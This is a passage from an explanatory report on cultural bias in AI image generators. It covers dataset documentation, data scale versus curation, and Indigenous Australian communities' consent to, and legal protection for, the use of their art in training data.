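The repair can also make a good picture worse. Compared with the expanded prompt, the full system lowered the score for 8 of the 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion XL and for 10 with FLUX.1 dev. The score for a Cham tower rose from 66.7 to 100 with Stable Diffusion XL but fell from 66.7 to 33.3 with FLUX.1 dev. The system also adds one and a half to two minutes per picture, and people have not yet rated the results.

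This approach needs only one or two good photographs of a subject, and replacing a bad one requires no retraining. But someone has to prepare the photographs and sources for every subject in advance. Thai and colleagues took theirs from the web, including Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, so images of subjects that those sites cover poorly would be the hardest to correct.

### A questionnaire for art datasets

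Dataset makers can at least record what is missing. *Artsheets for Art Datasets* (Srinivasan, Denton and colleagues, 2021) adapts Datasheets, a general questionnaire for datasets, to art and music. It has 44 questions in eight groups, including new groups on where the works come from and on AI-generated content.

Liao and colleagues filled in the questionnaire for ArtBench-10, their 2022 collection of mostly Western art. The table paraphrases some of the questions that relate to culture, with their answers.

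| Question | Answer for ArtBench-10 |
|---|---|
| Did the makers consult art historians, Indigenous groups and others with a stake in the works? | Only the paper's authors took part. |
| By what process did Indigenous and minority groups approve the use of their works? | Such works are underrepresented, and copyrighted works fall under fair use. |
| Is there permission to collect and show sacred or secret objects? | The rules of the source websites govern this. |
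| What is the background of the people who labelled the works? | One is a visiting researcher in Kyoto who studies ukiyo-e, and one is a Scottish writer on alchemy. Nothing is known about the WikiArt volunteers. |
| How did the makers ensure a range of communities and regions? | The paper has statistics on artists and periods. |

Two of these responses do not answer the question. The one about approval describes no process, and the one about communities and regions refers to figures that do not break the works down by either. Still, the form shows that nobody outside the team had a say, which readers would not learn from the dataset's description as balanced and high-quality. But the form led to no correction. Liao and colleagues did not expect the contents to change and did not let other people contribute.

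Srinivasan and colleagues tested the questionnaire on ArtEmis, a dataset of people's emotional responses to works from WikiArt. They found no information about who those people were, so a reader cannot tell whose feelings a model trained on the dataset would learn.

### Whether documentation has changed what developers do

Museums and libraries have adopted datasheets to some extent. *Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets* (Alkemade, Claeyssens and colleagues, 2023) offers a template for them and lists several institutions' and researchers' datasets that already have datasheets, including one of 15,000 images of European paintings.

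Many heritage professionals, however, treat the form as a substitute for correcting the data. Alkemade and colleagues regard a historical collection as a record and consider it inappropriate to "balance" one. They recommend warning users that historical data is mostly unsuitable for present-day applications. This need not conflict with the aims of generator developers, because a museum can leave its record unchanged while a developer weights a copy of it, as long as the developer knows how the collection came about.

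*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers that introduced datasheets and a similar form for models have over 2,000 citations each. But studies it cites found that completed forms are often inconsistent or incomplete, and that organisations have little incentive to fill them in.

Large companies can also describe a dataset without letting anyone check it. Wang and colleagues published the shares of several languages in their 100 billion image-text pairs, but withheld the data and the software for collecting it, citing standard industrial policy. They point out that other researchers could gather similar data from the public web. Few could afford to collect that much, and the result would still be a different dataset.

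Participants in the Beyond Bias workshops also knew what was in their own small collections but not what the underlying model was trained on. The forms have made some published datasets easier to judge, but there is little sign that they have changed what the leading developers collect.

### More data or better-chosen data

The best evidence that simply collecting more data helps is the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Recognition models trained on ten times as much data were better at telling where household photographs came from. Rare languages also gained more than common ones, and the difference grew with model size. Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the data, was among the languages that benefited.

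More data of the same kind did not change the models' biases, though. Given a choice between the labels "male" and "female" for a randomly chosen image, the models picked "male" 83% to 88% of the time, whether they had trained on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion pairs. This is to be expected, since the proportions stayed the same. If image generators behave similarly, a larger dataset could teach them to draw more kinds of houses without changing which house they draw when a prompt names no country.

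With the larger dataset, the accuracy gap between regions of the world shrank for all three model sizes. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs changed the gap between richer and poorer homes by less than one percentage point for each model, and for one model the gap widened. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that the larger dataset reduced differences in accuracy between groups.

Choosing from a wider range of web pages can help even without making the dataset larger. In a version of the *No Filter* comparison with a billion quality-filtered pairs per model, the model trained on translated pairs from the whole web recognised 48.3% of the household objects in Dollar Street, compared with 46.1% for the English-only model. It also did better on landmarks, but was less accurate at matching images with captions in COCO (52.8% compared with 56.7%).

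That 2.2-point gain is larger than the 1.2 points that the largest DeepMind model gained on Dollar Street objects from ten times as much data. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and datasets, but it suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should stop discarding non-English pages before collecting ten times as many pages.

Nobody has made the equivalent comparison for image generators. A fair test would fine-tune one copy of a model on, say, 10,000 pictures chosen by people from one culture, and another copy on 10,000 random web pictures for the same number of steps. People from that culture would then judge both models' images. The same people would have to caption both training sets, to separate the effect of the choice of pictures from that of caption quality.

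Small projects suggest that a few chosen pictures are sometimes enough. CCUB has at most 24 pictures of clothing per country, far fewer than the hundred or more that early versions of Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a painter or a face, yet people noticed an improvement. The most likely reason is that the model's original training data already included pictures of such clothing, so it needed only a little more training to draw it. Current models have probably been trained on more of these pictures, so they may gain less from the same additions.

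Steering a model toward a subject cannot help if the model has seen almost no images of it, and adding more web data may not help either. CRAFT found that nearly all the online pictures of some old film and cartoon characters are copies of the same few blurry frames. A larger crawl would collect more of these copies, and giving them more weight in training would repeat them more often. Getting better images would require scanning the original film.

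## Indigenous art and the right to stay out of a dataset

Some people don't want pictures of their culture in training data, although projects that add pictures of neglected cultures usually assume that they do. The art of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, the First Nations of Australia, is a well-documented case. These peoples have spoken more than 250 languages, and their art has no single style. Many designs belong to a family or clan, and a painter may need the right descent, age and training to use one. The owners of such a design may prefer to keep pictures of it out of datasets.

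### AI imitations on sale

By mid-2024, sellers were offering cheap AI-generated "Indigenous art" on the stock-image site Adobe Stock and the online marketplace Etsy, according to the Cowra Guardian's *Aboriginal artists warn against AI generated art*. Crikey found dozens of such pictures, labelled as AI-generated, on Adobe Stock and its competitor Shutterstock, although these sites often have policies meant to protect Indigenous culture. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC (2025), reported hundreds on Adobe Stock in August.

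Guenzler (2025), in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks*, reported that many of the "Indigenous Australians" in Adobe Stock's AI-generated pictures did not look Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander and had random body markings with no meaning for any clan. Arts Law, a legal service for artists, explains in *The problem with AI generated images* that real markings are unique to each language group, hold sacred knowledge and are governed by strict rules, so even Aboriginal people cannot simply invent their own. Arts Law adds that some of the picture descriptions used outdated racist terms. If a developer collected these pictures for training, the descriptions could become captions.

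In another case, history-themed Facebook pages shared a picture of a towering painted figure on a rock face as an ancient image of Wandjina, a creation spirit sacred to the Worrora, Ngarinyin and Wununbul peoples of Western Australia. *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'*, a fact check in National Indigenous Times, found signs of AI, including a visitor in the picture with an impossibly long arm. Experts and a local Indigenous artist said the figure looked nothing like the region's art.

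The ABC could not establish how many of the pictures First Nations people had made or helped to make. Imitation by non-Indigenous makers also predates AI. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated that the market for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art and crafts had sales of at least A$250 million in 2019–20, of which products by non-Indigenous makers took up to A$54 million, roughly a fifth (cited in EconoTimes, *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control*, 2026). These figures predate current image generators, so they don't measure losses from AI.

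The National Association for the Visual Arts wants developers to get artists' consent before training on their work, name the artists and pay for licences. In its July 2025 survey of more than 890 visual artists, 73% supported compensation for training, EconoTimes reports. Artists who support compensation may still prefer that their work not be used at all. The Pitjantjatjara artist Sally Scales says AI pictures can weaken artists' control over their work and its cultural meaning.

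### Why copyright fits badly

Copyright belongs to the author of a particular work and lasts for a limited time, in Australia usually until 70 years after the author's death. Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* contrasts this with First Nations traditions, in which a group often holds knowledge collectively and keeps adapting it, and the group's own protocols determine who may use it. Despite the article's title, Australia had not passed such laws by December 2026.

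An Australian court considered this mismatch in 1998, after a textile company copied a painting by John Bulun Bulun, an artist of the Ganalbingu people. The painting showed a waterhole of great importance to the clan, which argued that it had a share in the copyright. The judge ruled that Bulun Bulun alone owned the copyright, but that he had a duty to the clan not to exploit the painting in ways that broke its customary law. The clan might have had a remedy if he had failed to act against the company.

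That duty is little help against an image generator. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so a new picture that imitates hundreds of painters without copying a substantial part of any one painting probably doesn't infringe copyright. The copies a developer makes during training are a separate legal question, but only the paintings' copyright owners could sue over them, and nobody owns copyright in rock art that is thousands of years old.

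Some designs also carry restrictions on who may see them. Several paintings made in the early 1970s at Papunya, in the Northern Territory, show designs meant only for initiated men, and museums have kept some of these off display. Copyright restricts copying and publishing but not who may look at a work, and its restrictions end when it expires.

Consumer law helps when a seller lies about who made something. In 2019, a court fined Birubi Art A$2.3 million for presenting souvenirs made in Indonesia as Aboriginal art. But the law does not stop sellers who label an imitation as AI-generated, as many on stock-image sites do.

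### Australian law and policy in late 2026

In Australia, Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) means Indigenous peoples' rights to their knowledge, heritage and art, including what a community holds in common. Australian law doesn't recognise ICIP as a legal right, although existing rights such as copyright protect parts of it. IP Australia, the government's intellectual property agency, says people it consulted found the protection of Indigenous knowledge "incomplete and fragmented".

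The government has promised a stand-alone law and budgeted A$13.4 million over four years to develop it. Officials met with communities between March and June 2024. According to the Office for the Arts' *Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property*, they were still exploring legislative options. IP Australia describes such a law as a complex, long-term project and suggests smaller steps in the meantime. Australia has also signed a 2024 treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge, as the Queensland Law Handbook notes, but it mainly requires patent applicants to disclose their sources, so it wouldn't protect a painted design.

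A separate debate about AI and copyright has moved faster. In October 2025, the government refused to let developers copy works for training without permission. Harley (2025), in *Protecting Indigenous creativity in the age of AI*, welcomed this because Indigenous creators see copyright as recognizing cultural authority as well as ownership. By October 2026, industry groups feared a reversal. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) understood that ministers were considering statutory licensing, where the law permits a use in return for payment, and extended collective licensing, where an agency can license works by artists who never joined it. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and others objected in a letter that developers could then use works unless the owners opted out.

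On November 24, 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia. Bansal (2026) points out in *AI is learning from creators' work* that a payment scheme assumes companies may train on the work once they pay. Shine Lawyers, which is investigating a possible class action, is instead testing whether companies needed permission. The recommendation is not law, and Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027.

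None of these options would clearly let a clan refuse. The recommendation mentions language models and training in Australia, while the companies behind most leading image generators are American or Chinese and probably train elsewhere. A copyright scheme pays copyright owners, so a clan that owns a design but not its copyright might receive no money. Under an opt-out system, the clan might have no standing to opt out.

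### One request to a museum

Indigenous researchers have addressed this gap with the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE covers who benefits from data and who makes decisions about it. It complements the earlier FAIR principles, which are meant to make data easy to share by keeping it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

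Suppose an AI company asks an Australian museum for 12,000 photographs of its collection, 2,000 of which show Aboriginal material: bark paintings by an artist who died in 1950, canvases by living painters, ceremonial objects and portraits of people. If the museum considered only copyright, it would need licences for the recent canvases but could hand over the photographs of the bark paintings at once, because copyright in the paintings has expired. It might therefore first release some of the designs that are most restricted under Aboriginal customary law.

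| CARE principle | What it asks for | What it would mean for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous communities gain from the use of their data | The company offers the communities something they want, such as income or a tool for their own archives. Better pictures for its customers would not be enough. |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples govern data about them | The museum asks the custodians of each design, even where it owns the object and the copyright has expired. |
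| Responsibility | Data users build respectful relationships and show how they support the community | The company explains what it will train and pays for the time that custodians spend on the decision. |
| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first, including in future uses | The museum considers whether the company will publish the model, since nobody could recall the copies. |

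Most of the difference between CARE and an opt-out system could come from communities that never answered. Suppose the custodians approve 600 of the photographs and refuse 500, and the museum can't reach anyone with authority over the other 900. An opt-out system would include those 900, while CARE would exclude them because nobody with authority has agreed.

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* position paper (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, grew out of two workshops in Honolulu in 2019. Participants came from Australia, New Zealand, North America and the Pacific, and the paper does not claim to speak for Indigenous peoples as a whole. Its guidelines include respect for data sovereignty, which overlaps with CARE. They also call for designers to start from a particular place and community, and to base a system's governance on that community's protocols. A general image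 model for customers worldwide is not designed this way. The museum could therefore ask whether anyone in the communities wants an image generator, or whether a private search tool for their own photographs would be more useful. One prototype in the paper, an app that gives the Hawaiian names of objects in photographs, addresses a need of this kind.

Neither document is law, and both leave difficult decisions to the people involved. Two clans may both have rights in a design, or elders and younger artists may disagree. The museum would also need more than two years of one person's time if the 2,000 photographs concerned 40 groups and each consultation took three weeks of staff time. A company in a hurry might train only on the other 10,000 photographs, leaving the dataset with no Aboriginal works at all.

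A refusal may also come too late for pictures that are already online. Wikimedia Commons, which supplies many art datasets, accepts only files that anyone may reuse, even commercially. That rule is hard to reconcile with a design that only some people may paint. *Wikimedia and GLAMs* (Janke, 2026) describes Wikimedia Australia's new guide to ICIP and Indigenous data sovereignty, which the Indigenous lawyer Terri Janke's firm worked on. Such guidance could affect what museums upload in future, but it cannot remove pictures from datasets that developers have already copied.

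### Whether inclusion would help

The argument for inclusion is that a model trained on few genuine pictures of Aboriginal people produces made-up markings and faces, which then circulate as if they were real. If museums and artists withhold their pictures, a web search for "Aboriginal art" will still find the fakes on stock-image sites, and the next model may be trained on them. Genuine pictures, with captions that name the artist and the artist's people, would at least give that model better examples.

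Opponents can reply that accuracy is the wrong goal for some designs. A wrong pleat in a generated saree is just a mistake, but a correct copy of a sacred marking could be worse than a meaningless one, because it would reveal or misuse something real. The Wandjina fake offended people partly because it was wrong, but a perfect imitation would still have come from someone with no right to paint the spirit.

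More training pictures also make imitation easier. Early versions of Stable Diffusion needed as few as a hundred images to imitate a painter, so adding a single museum's photographs might make imitation possible. Buyers who want cheap decoration may then have less reason to pay an artist. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* similarly warns that greater inclusion in training data could worsen the harms of image generators.

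Staying out of a dataset gives limited protection. Someone could collect a few dozen pictures from gallery websites and fine-tune a model on them. Some systems also accept a reference picture, so they can imitate a painting that was never in the training set. Keeping designs out of the main dataset makes imitation less convenient for casual users, but it probably won't stop a determined seller.

The arguments for inclusion and for staying out partly concern different pictures. Many of the errors on Adobe Stock were in pictures of people, and photographs of Aboriginal people at work or at home could correct some of them without revealing any clan's designs. These photographs would also need consent, and many communities restrict pictures of people who have died. The case for including everyday scenes seems strong if the people shown agree. It is much weaker for restricted designs, because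 the people with authority over them may consider any generated version a violation.

Indigenous artists also disagree about AI. In Canada, O'Malley (2026) interviewed Koyah Morgan-Banke, a model and designer from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations, for *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*. Morgan-Banke is excited about AI for analysing scientific data but calls its effect on creative work "horrifying". Other artists may want to use generators in their work, which a ban on all Indigenous material would make harder.

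### Licensed and community-run models

Licensing could meet part of the objection, since artists already license their designs for ordinary products. The Australian government's page *Lauren Rogers fake arts cost to culture* shows a bookshop's canvas bag with a design by Lauren Rogers and a label that names her and her link to the Ngarabal Nation. A generated picture is harder to label this way, because it may draw on thousands of works in proportions that nobody can measure. A developer could pay every artist in the training set equally, but a buyer still wouldn't know whose tradition the picture came from.

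Consent must also come from whoever has the right to give it. At one of the workshops that Prasad and colleagues describe, participants chose whether to release their own datasets. Individual consent is enough for one person's embroidery, but a painter who uses a clan's design may need the clan's agreement before licensing the painting for training, even if the painter owns the copyright.

A community could instead run its own model. If it fine-tuned an open model with LoRA, it could keep the file of learned changes on its own computers, restrict who uses it, and delete it if elders changed their minds. Withdrawing pictures from a large shared model is much harder and may require retraining it. However, the open model may already have learned from the community's art without permission. Participants in Prasad and colleagues' workshops raised similar concerns about commercial models trained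 on undisclosed data.

The best-known working example is in speech rather than art. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition software from recordings that Māori speakers contributed, and shares the data only on terms meant to benefit Māori. The software was clearly useful to that community because it made decades of broadcasts easier to search. A community that finds no comparable use for an image generator has a good reason to keep its art out of the training data.
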